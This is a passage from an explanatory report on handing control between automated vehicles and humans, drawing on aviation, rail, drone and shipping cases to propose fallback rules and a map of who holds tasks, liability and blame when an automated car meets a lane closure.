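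A remote assistant can interpret an officer's gesture for a stationary car that has to move out of the way, because the car can wait a few seconds. A moving car that has to stop does not have that time, so the ADS must recognise the instruction itself. The UN texts approved in June 2026 do not settle how remote assistance should work, and the drafting group has listed it as a subject for later.

### Writing a remote fallback rule

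A usable rule has to specify which requests may wait, how soon a human will respond, what the vehicle does in the meantime and who may authorise something unusual. The response times below are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set the actual ones from evidence.

| Situation | May it wait? | Human responds within | What the vehicle does meanwhile | Who authorises the next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
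| Unsure about a dark signal | Yes | 30 s | Waits where it does not block the junction | Assistant |
| Can pass an obstruction only by breaking a traffic rule | Yes | 60 s | Stays stopped with hazard lights on | Specially trained assistant; ADS checks the path |
| Blocking a live lane or an emergency vehicle | No; goes to the front of the queue | 10 s | Moves aside if it safely can | Emergency-trained assistant or officer |
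| Has been in a collision | No; goes to the front of the queue | 10 s | Does not move | Emergency-trained assistant, after a check around and under the car |
| Officer signals it to stop | No | No human needed | Stops at once | Officer |
| Has lost its connection | It cannot ask | No promise possible | Performs its own fallback | ADS, until the link returns |

The rule must also state how large a surge of requests the promise covers. If 300 cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the company needs 150 assistants to start on every request within 30 seconds, more than twice as many as Waymo has on duty. A company that will not pay for that many assistants has to design cars that request help less often or can wait out of the way.

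A driverless taxi approaching the lane closure at 100 km/h has little time to get remote help. If its sensors first detect the cones at 90 metres, it must brake before requesting help. If the closure is on its map, it can follow the timetable set out earlier for a fallback user, and a remote assistant who confirms within ten seconds that the next lane is open can spare the passengers a stop. If the assistant takes 20 seconds, the taxi will already have stopped.

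## How do ships, trains and aircraft handle takeover?

The Level 3 car approaching the cones gives an untrained person about ten seconds to take over, and it can usually stop if that person does nothing. Few other vehicles both give a person so little time and can stop so easily.

| Vehicle | Time for a human to take over | Is stopping safe? | Training of the human | Who has final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
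| Level 3 car on a motorway | About ten seconds | Usually on the shoulder, less so in a lane | A driving licence | The person in the driving seat, once they take over |
| Airliner in cruise | Minutes, if the crew keep it stable | It cannot stop | Professional, with regular simulator sessions | The captain, with one exception for collision avoidance |
| Small drone | Seconds to minutes | It can hover or land while the battery lasts | Often an online course and test | The remote pilot, or a preset programme if the link fails |
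| Automated metro train | Minutes, once it has stopped | Usually, but not in a burning tunnel | Professional, specific to the line | The signalling system and the control centre |
| Autonomous cargo ship | Minutes in a channel, hours in open sea | Only with room to drift or anchor | Professional mariners | The master, aboard or ashore |

### Air France 447

A takeover can go wrong even in aviation, which has the best-trained people and, in cruise, a good deal of time. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, describe the accident in detail in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

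The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

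| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the co-pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| About 1 min 30 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
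| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot made a deliberate input almost at once, which is an excellent takeover by the measure that car researchers use, but the input was wrong. Within a minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly. The planned response was to keep the aircraft steady, recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and set the nose angle and thrust from a procedure, but neither co-pilot called for that procedure.

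The problem was harder to diagnose because of how the cockpit warnings worked. The crew got no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings behind the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

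The two co-pilots had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but neither had trained for it, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. Airline pilots spend most of their cruise hours with the autopilot on, so those hours are a poor substitute for practice. Other crews had met the same fault and repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but nobody had noticed the pattern.

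BEA concluded more broadly that safety models relying on a crew assume the crew will first steady the aircraft and then quickly work out what is wrong. These two defences aren't independent, because one surprise can remove both. That is worrying for Level 3 cars, whose users have less time and no colleague beside them. However, this was a single accident, so it can't show how often trained crews fail.

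On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of flight AF447, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) describes a gulf between the crash report, which focused mainly on the pilots, and the longer chain of causes that the court set out. The gulf is probably narrower, since the investigators also listed training, displays and poor feedback among the factors. Their job did not include assigning blame. The convictions are not final, as both companies said they would appeal. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) confirms that the company is taking the case to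 France's highest court.

### Überlingen and the rule that followed

The crew of Air France 447 never worked out what was wrong. Seven years earlier, on 1 July 2002, another crew received two clear instructions that contradicted each other.

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call each instruction a resolution advisory.

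The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The controller, who did not know this, repeated the order 14 seconds after first giving it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died. The Boeing crew had told the controller that they were following the TCAS instruction to descend only 13 seconds before the collision.

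In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's BFU investigators blamed the confusion partly on international regulations, national regulations, and manufacturers' and airlines' instructions, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. One TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably think the controller's instructions took priority. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating a night shift in which one controller worked while the other rested.

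The same danger had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide in 2001. Japan's report on that case, published eleven days after the Überlingen collision, recommended the same remedy. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, changed its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller's instruction, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamental needs such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

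Either TCAS or the controller could have separated the two aircraft. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A fixed order of precedence makes this much less likely, whether or not TCAS gives better instructions than a controller. It also means a crew doesn't have to decide which to trust with half a minute left.

Automated instructions should not always take priority. On Air France 447, the guidance bars on the pilots' displays vanished and reappeared, and they may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. TCAS deserves priority because it does one narrow job, coordinates with the other aircraft and gives an order that a crew can carry out in seconds. A rule of precedence should therefore specify which instruction takes priority and in what situation.

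### Fewer pilots, and AI in the cockpit

European rules currently require two pilots on all jet airliners. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, for up to two and a half hours at a time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that this arrangement is as safe as having two pilots on duty.

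Much of the difficulty lies in the handover. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, eight times as long as the Air France 447 emergency. The study's own simulator trials found no effect of grogginess on performance, but they had few participants. Most pilots in the trials struggled to keep to a fixed recovery period. Several called it unrealistic, and a captain woken by an emergency is unlikely to wait before acting.

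A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. In one simulation, this took about 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that detected illness as reliably, especially when a pilot was only partly impaired. They also found no substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot catches the other's mistakes. Toilet breaks are another problem, because a pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in and the average healthy pilot needs a break after a little more than two hours.

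The manufacturers had not shared details of some of their planned systems, so the finding is that the safety case is missing, which is a weaker claim than that the idea is dangerous. EASA wants further research and new cockpit technology before going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that a decision on the rules is unlikely before the end of the decade.

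EASA's work on artificial intelligence is still at the proposal stage. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. At Level 0 the AI only processes information, at Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person could realistically perform the expected role when things go wrong.

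EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply them to each branch of aviation, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. Neither the proposals nor the draft guidance yet allows an airline to replace a pilot with software.

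### Drones that lose their link, and air taxis

When a drone loses its control link, nobody can take over, so the operator has to choose the response before take-off. Small camera drones typically climb to a preset height, fly back to where they started and land. If a crane on the way is taller than that height, this fallback makes the drone fly into it. Under a bridge, climbing is dangerous, so hovering or landing on the spot is better. European product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way of regaining the link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the risk to other people.

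If a larger drone that shares the sky with other aircraft loses the link to its pilot, it follows a route that controllers know in advance. In the United States, it also transmits the code 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link. Because controllers can predict the drone's path, they can keep other traffic away from it.

Air taxis without a pilot aboard will need more than a preset route. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) describes a hypothetical air taxi over a dense city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, communications are failing and another aircraft has entered the same corridor. The onboard AI, a remote operator and air traffic control might each choose a different response. An air taxi can hover while they agree on one, but hovering drains the battery fast.

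The article, an opinion piece by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, proposes sorting decisions in advance. The machine would make some alone, need a human to confirm others, and in an emergency could act first, with review afterwards. It would also record every handover. This is sensible but incomplete. The Überlingen collision happened with two authorised sources of instructions, so an air taxi also needs a rule for which instruction to follow when two arrive together.

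### Trains

Urban railways use five grades of automation, from the international standard IEC 62290.

| Grade | What the machine does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast | Drive |
| 2 | Drives between stations | Start the train, watch the track, take over after a fault |
| 3 | Drives and watches for hazards | Look after doors and emergencies, not necessarily from the front |
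| 4 | Runs the train completely | Nothing; the train may be empty of staff |

Railways decided long ago that the protection system overrides the driver on speed and stop signals. At every grade of automation from 1 upwards, it can brake against the driver's wishes.

If anything goes wrong on a train, the usual fallback is to brake to a stop. This works because the signalling treats the track under a stopped train as occupied and holds the next train back. A car that stops in a motorway lane has no such protection and depends on the drivers behind noticing it.

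Stopping is the right default for nearly every fault on a train, but a fire in a tunnel is an exception. In November 1972 a dining car caught fire inside Japan's 14-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped the train at once, as their rules required, and 30 people died. Japan's national railway then changed the rule so that a burning train keeps going until it is out of the tunnel.

Long waits are also dangerous. In March 2018, passengers on trains stranded near Lewisham in south London gave up waiting and climbed down beside electrified rails. A stopped train is therefore safe only for a limited time, which depends on heat, crowding and toilets as much as on engineering. Before evacuating people onto the track, staff have to stop other trains and make sure the power is off.

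After a fault on an automated train, control centre staff find out what has failed and whether the track ahead is clear, then authorise someone to drive. On London's Docklands Light Railway, a Grade 3 line, the attendant on board can unlock a control panel at the front. On a Grade 4 line, if the control centre can't restart the train remotely, somebody may have to walk along the tunnel to reach it.

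The person then drives slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. If a curve limits that distance to 50 metres, and they take two seconds to react and brake at 1 m/s², the maximum safe speed is about 29 km/h. The service is slow, but the takeover starts from a standstill with a trained person who has been briefed on the situation, which is true of hardly any car takeover.

### Ships

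The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships at a meeting that ended on 22 May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments are to test the voluntary code and report what they learn.

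The code covers remotely operated ships as well as autonomous ones, even when they have a crew aboard, according to *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of an advanced draft. That scope fits the industry's direction. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the ship-certification body ABS, sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

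The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. This makes clear who is in charge and preserves a very old principle of the sea. But a master ashore sees only what the sensors send and can act only through the communications link. Yi's article on air taxis warns that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome, and this applies equally to a master ashore.

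The code brings remote operations centres into the design and approval of these ships. Staff there may supervise a ship or steer it, as with remote assistance and remote driving on the road. They usually have longer to respond than remote operators of road vehicles, but the ship may be days away from anyone who could board it.

A ship also has no easy way to stop somewhere safe, as a car can on the hard shoulder. A large loaded vessel can need several kilometres to stop, and it steers poorly at low speed because the rudder needs water flowing past it. Once stopped, it drifts with no fixed position. If it drifts at 1 metre a second, about two knots, it takes five and a half hours to reach a hazard 20 kilometres away, but only three minutes and 20 seconds to reach shallow water 200 metres away.

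The right fallback depends on where the ship is and what still works. In open sea, a ship that has lost only its communication link can slow down, keep avoiding other vessels, and hold its position or follow a preset route to a waiting area. A ship that loses engine power in shallow water can anchor. In a narrow channel, a ship may need a crew on board or a tug already alongside, because help sent after the failure will arrive too late.

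A crew may be able to do little when a ship loses power. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power about four minutes before it hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The people on board dropped an anchor, but it did not stop the ship in time. They also sent a distress call, which led police to halt traffic. Six road workers on the bridge died, but many more people could easily have been killed. A fallback plan for a crewless ship should include a distress call and somebody who can make it within seconds.

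### What cars can borrow

Practice also helps car drivers, though they are unlikely to train in a simulator twice a year. Drivers in the pooled experiments took over about a second faster on their second attempt, so a carmaker could require a rehearsed takeover before a new owner may use a Level 3 system, and another every few months. The rehearsal would have to include a hard case. Air France 447's co-pilots had practised handling the fault they met, but not in the conditions they faced, and a calm handover on an empty road might prepare an owner just as badly for cones in heavy traffic.

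A short routine that is safe to follow before the person understands the problem would be easier to teach. A driver, for example, might look up, hold the lane and slow gently before thinking about moving over. Researchers would need to test this, because slowing can be dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

A fixed rule about whose command takes priority transfers best to road vehicles in narrow conflicts. Regulation No. 157, for example, already lets the automated system weaken a steering input that would cause an imminent collision. The full TCAS arrangement does not transfer, because it relies on two aircraft coordinating their avoidance manoeuvres, and the vehicle beside an automated car usually has a human driver whose actions are hard to predict.

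Cars have no equivalent of an aircraft's second pilot. A car's monitoring system may detect a sleeping user sooner than a pilot would notice that a colleague was incapacitated, but it cannot ask a question and detect that the answer makes no sense.

Independent investigators could examine some road crashes, but there are far too many to give each one the years of work that Air France 447 received. They could start with failed takeovers, including those that injured no one. The near-collision over Japan showed that TCAS and controllers could give conflicting instructions more than a year before the Überlingen collision, but the rule changed only after 71 people died at Überlingen.

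## How can responsibility be mapped between humans and machines?

The master of a crewless ship can be responsible for it from an office ashore, even while the link to the ship is down. Whether that is fair depends on whether "responsible" means having a job to do, causing an outcome, being legally liable for it or deserving blame for it. After a crash, someone different may be responsible in each sense.

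### One collision, four answers

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these four meanings, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The team, mostly from the University of York, works through an invented collision at sea. A remote operator is steering an uncrewed cargo ship and sees another ship ahead. The link fails before the operator can change course, and the cargo ship starts steering itself. Its camera lenses are covered in salt because nobody has maintained them properly, so its software cannot identify the other ship in time. The ships collide, and several people on the other ship die.

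| Meaning | Question | Answer for this collision |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The remote operator, the owner, the manufacturer, the makers of the cameras and software, and the communications provider all had part of the job |
| Cause | What contributed to it? | The lost link, the salt, the software's failure and the manufacturer's decision that the system was safe, among others |
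| Legal liability | Who can be made to pay, or face punishment? | The manufacturer, if a product liability claim succeeds |
| Blame | Who could have acted differently, knew enough to do so, and fell short? | Probably the owner, who could foresee the salt; the operator only if they failed to raise the alarm |

Each meaning of responsibility has its own conditions. In the York scheme, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together produced the outcome, so most crashes have many causes. Negligence also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm within its scope. People deserve blame only if they could practically have done otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of ordinary care. The operator therefore deserves no blame for failing to steer, even though steering was their job, because they could not send a command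 over a dead link.

Porter and colleagues hold that a machine can have tasks and cause outcomes, but cannot be liable or deserve blame. No legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot choose to act otherwise. Saying that "the car was responsible" therefore doesn't identify who must pay or who must fix the fault. Companies can be liable, sometimes without being at fault, as when an employer has to pay for harm caused by an employee's negligence.

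### Duties should follow ability

A person should have a duty only if they can actually perform it. The argument has four steps:

1. The point of giving someone a duty is to get something done, such as steering round the cones.
2. A duty achieves this only if the person has the information, time and means to act.
3. Blaming people for what they could not have done is unfair, and does little to prevent the next crash.
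4. Each duty should therefore go to someone who can perform it in the conditions in which it will arise.

One could object to the second step that a duty to respond instantly may keep drivers more alert, even if nobody can meet it. But in that case the rule should require alertness instead. A duty to stay alert would also contradict the maker of a Level 3 car, who has told the user that they may watch a film.

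If responsibility depends on ability, people could escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. A user could get drunk, or a manufacturer could leave out a sensor and then argue that the car failed to detect traffic cones. Ability therefore has to include what someone could have done earlier.

The argument covers tasks and blame but does not settle who should compensate the injured. There are good reasons to make an insurer pay an injured road worker quickly and argue about fault later, even though the insurer has no control over the car.

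Porter and colleagues propose four similar tests for a fair role: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is taking over an automated vehicle instantly. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, adopt the principle that people's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome.

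### How to build the map

The York team starts with a harmful event, real or imagined, and draws the chain of causes that led to it. They then add who had which task, who might be liable and who might deserve blame. When control of a vehicle passes between human and machine, going through the journey in order is easier.

The designer first lists the phases: before engagement, automated driving, request pending, just after takeover, fallback and stopped. The designer then lists the actors: the user, the ADS, the manufacturer and the owner, plus the operator and remote staff if the car belongs to a fleet. For each phase, the designer lists the duties and assigns each to an actor who can perform it with the time and information available. A company must also be accountable for every task the ADS performs.

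The designer then looks for duties that nobody has been assigned. For example, if a car stops in its lane because the user has had a stroke, somebody must call for help, and the user cannot. The car can make the call if the manufacturer has built it to do so.

Sharing a duty between two parties is also risky, as the Überlingen collision showed. It is safe when the map shows who acts first and whose command takes priority. For example, a user may take over, and the car stops if they don't.

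A manufacturer that draws up its own responsibility map could write "user must respond immediately" for every difficult case. Someone else therefore has to check the map against evidence, such as measured takeover times.

### Five hard cases

Suppose the car issues its request 28 metres from a lorry parked at the closure, one second before it would hit it. Even if the user brakes after 0.69 seconds, the fastest average in the pooled experiments, and slows at 8 m/s², the car hits the lorry at about 91 km/h. If the car brakes equally hard from the moment of the request, the impact speed is about 65 km/h. Because the user can do almost nothing to reduce the impact, the duty to brake stays with the ADS, and the manufacturer is responsible for the late detection.

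In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Visual Expert, an expert's own website, the system identified her 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before alerting the safety driver. Uber had built in the delay to reduce false alarms. But the safety driver was supposed to watch the road throughout, so her duty to act did not depend on the alert, unlike that of a Level 3 user watching a film.

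A sleeping user cannot respond to a takeover request, but could usually have stayed awake or left the system off when exhausted. It is fair to require the user to stay awake and the car to detect sleep and stop. If the car hits the cones while the user sleeps, the ADS was still driving and the manufacturer should be held responsible for the collision. If the car stops properly in its lane and someone runs into it, the user's sleep is one of the causes and may deserve some blame. A user who fainted would deserve no blame, even though the car would have stopped for the same reason, that the user could not respond.

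Suppose the user grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into a car in the next lane, when doing nothing would have led to a safe stop. The swerve and the alarm that startled the user are both causes of the crash. It is fair to expect the user to drive only as carefully as someone who has just looked up can. The manufacturer's duty is to check that the user is looking at the road before the car accepts their input. The lower standard of care should not apply to someone who swerves to get past the queue.

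Responsibility for a missed software update depends on who knew about it. If the owner ignores a clear message about a fault in recognising cones, they have failed to do something easy. But the manufacturer can do more by blocking automated driving until the owner installs a critical fix. If it does not, it should share the liability. A friend who borrows the car and never saw the message has no duty to install anything.

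In the last case, the system switches itself off two seconds before impact, and the company says that a human was driving. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017) called this kind of handover a "hot potato". The human had the controls, but for less time than the average person needs to make a first input. Responsibility should pass to the human only after they have had a fair chance to use the controls, even though control itself can pass in an instant.

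In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told Congress that manufacturers should have to collect data on a crash if the automation was active at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The crash would then still count in the company's figures if the automation switched off just before impact.

### A protected period after the request

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023), a law professor and a safety engineer, propose rules that American states could adopt. They divide driving into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes. Their transition rules specify when the human and when the "computer driver" has the main responsibility for avoiding harm.

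*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) describes the computer driver as a legal fiction. A court would ask whether the software drove as carefully as an attentive, sober human would have. If it did not, the manufacturer would be responsible. An injured person could then bring an ordinary negligence claim instead of having to prove a defect in the software.

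Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* proposes a protected period for handovers, during which the human cannot be contributorily negligent. Contributory negligence is carelessness by an injured person that helped cause their injury, and under some American rules it bars them from any compensation. With a protected period, a manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that the user should have reacted within three seconds.

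The natural length for the grace period is at least ten seconds. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) gives the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 as an example of such a period. It also raises doubt about whether a reasonable driver could always take over in that time, since the car might hand over in a situation no driver could recover from. Treating ten seconds as a minimum lets a court allow more time in such a case.

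Ten seconds is probably too short for the slowest people in the takeover experiments. It is also generous to someone who looks up after three seconds, sees road workers ahead and does nothing. Koopman's rules also require people to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should. This is fair, but it brings back the argument about what the person knew, which a fixed period is supposed to avoid.

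Manufacturers might also issue takeover requests freely to shift responsibility to the human after ten seconds. The rule can prevent this by treating a user who ignores a request for more than ten seconds as at fault, but not as the driver. The ADS is still driving until someone takes over or the car stops, and the manufacturer remains responsible for how it drives.

A rule about contributory negligence also does not change criminal law. JURIST warns that, unless a statute rules it out, a court could hold a Level 3 user criminally liable for an automation failure, whatever the owner's manual says.

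*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl to make the human a legal "supervisor" whose liability depends on whether the system gave adequate alerts and information. This test adapts better to the circumstances than a fixed period does, but it would probably cost more to apply because the parties would need experts to argue about what was adequate.

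### Gaps, scapegoats and control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that people usually hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible, or the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. But software that has learned to recognise traffic cones from examples has no complete specification, and a user watching a film is not operating it. The engineers could not predict the mistake and the user could not prevent it, so nobody seems to deserve the blame.

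Engineers can arguably be held responsible for a crash even if they didn't foresee the particular mistake that caused it. They know the system will make mistakes, and their company decides where the car may drive, how much testing is enough and what the car does when the system fails. The law can also make a company pay without proof of fault, so victims can be compensated even when nobody can be blamed. There may still be a few crashes that nobody could reasonably have prevented, as there are with ordinary cars.

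A more practical worry is that so many people contribute to a system that responsibility becomes "so diffuse as to lose its bite" (*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*). Naming in advance who is responsible for each duty helps with this.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that a person takes the blame for the failure of a complex system they barely controlled. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the crash of Air France 447. Certification did not cover the interaction between pilots and automation, so "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot", according to a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026).

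Porter and colleagues see the same pattern after the Uber crash. The safety driver pleaded guilty and was the only one held criminally liable. The company faced no charges despite well-documented engineering failures.

However, the person nearest the crash is sometimes at fault. The York team accepts that the safety driver was negligent, and a term that treats every operator as a scapegoat would excuse real carelessness. A more useful test is whether the blame is out of proportion to what the person could have done, and whether anyone whose earlier decisions contributed has escaped it. Courts can hold such parties responsible, as a Paris court did when it convicted Airbus and Air France, but that was 17 years after the plane crashed.

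In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard called meaningful human control. Its tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to track the relevant reasons that people have, and its tracing condition requires responsibility for that behaviour to be traceable to at least one human. A car that slows because people are working beside traffic cones meets the tracking condition. The tracing condition is not met if the only person who could be held responsible is a user who did not know the car could miss a closure.

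Critics can fairly object that meaningful human control is a vague standard, because its conditions do not rank the user's reason to get home against the road workers' reason to stay alive. It is also hard to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tried to do so with 24 drivers in a simulator, where the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning in every automated trial. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. But the ratings measure a feeling of control, and people can feel in control without being able to prevent a crash. Meaningful human control is probably most useful for checking a finished map of responsibility, by asking whether each named person could understand and influence what they answer for.

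### How people assign blame

Jurors and journalists may ignore even a careful division of responsibility between human and machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, that one got most of the blame, whether human or machine. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the difference in blame was 64 points on a 100-point scale. A user who takes over and makes matters worse can therefore expect harsh judgement.

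When both the human and the machine made a mistake, people blamed the human about 17 points more in the first two studies. They also blamed a machine less when it had a human backup (60 points) than when it drove alone (76 points). In two later studies, the gap between human and machine was 11 points and then only 3 in the largest sample, of 2,000 people, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

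Beckers and colleagues gave 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash. In each, a partially automated car asked its driver to take over immediately, and the driver failed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more than the manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but held them about ten points more responsible than attentive ones. It made no clear difference whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had daydreamed.

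These ratings may be more reasonable than they look. The researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, so a high score could mean "it was the driver's job" or "the driver deserves the blame". Watching the road is the driver's job in a partially automated car. The results are weaker evidence about Level 3 users, who are allowed to look away from the road.

People may still blame the humans on board a vehicle when those humans don't have to drive it. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about an ambulance whose crew would not have to steer or use the pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 held the crew most responsible, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The survey covered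 only one small station, and its staff may have been expressing professional pride as much as a view about fault.

People who blame a machine may shift some of that blame to the victim or user when told that the machine cannot legally be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American mock jurors divide fault for harm involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam. About 36% gave some of it to the AI. When told that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked to divide it again, they moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the cases involved a vehicle, but a road worker hit by an automated car could lose compensation in the same way. A map of responsibility should therefore assign the machine's share to the manufacturer in advance.

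The design of a job also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with six, four, two or one of the possible actions available. After a crash, those with one option felt less responsible than the others, but did not hold the developer more responsible. Having two options was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. A remote assistant who can only press "confirm" may therefore feel little responsibility for the result, and would be largely justified.

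### The map for the lane closure

This map covers the Level 3 car approaching the cones at 100 km/h. The liability column shows the liability that would follow if duties were matched to ability, but a country's statutes may differ.

| Phase | Duty | Who has the task | Who should be liable if it fails | Who may deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before engagement | Install safety updates | Owner | Owner; also the manufacturer if the car drives itself without a critical fix | An owner who ignored a clear warning |
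| Before engagement | Be fit to respond | User | User | A user who knew they were drunk or exhausted |
| Automated driving | Drive and detect the closure in time | ADS | Manufacturer | Managers who knew that it missed closures |
| Automated driving | Stay awake and in the seat | User | User, for harm that staying ready would have prevented | User, unless they fell ill |
| Request pending, first 10 s | Keep driving and give stronger warnings | ADS | Manufacturer | Managers who approved late or weak warnings |
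| Request pending, first 10 s | Look up and take over when ready | User | Nobody, for a slow response | A user who saw the danger and chose to do nothing |
| Just after takeover | Drive as carefully as the time allows | User | User; the manufacturer if nobody could have rescued the situation | A reckless user |
| Fallback | Stop in the safest place within reach | ADS | Manufacturer; also the user if they ignored the request | A user who could have responded |
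| Stopped | Switch on hazard lights and call for help | ADS | Manufacturer | Managers who left this out |
| Stopped | Get clear or move the car, if able | User | User | A user who could have done so safely |

The table has no column for cause because investigators can only work out the cause after a crash, partly from the control record.

This map still assigns steering just after takeover to both the user and the system. The user is steering, but Regulation No. 157 lets the system weaken an input that would cause an imminent collision. The map should add that the system takes priority only in that situation, and that the manufacturer is responsible if the system wrongly overrules the user.

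A full ten-second warning usually depends on the closure being on the car's map, but no one in the table is responsible for adding it. The road authority or its contractor could do this, because they know when workers set out the cones.

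## What does the law say about who answers?

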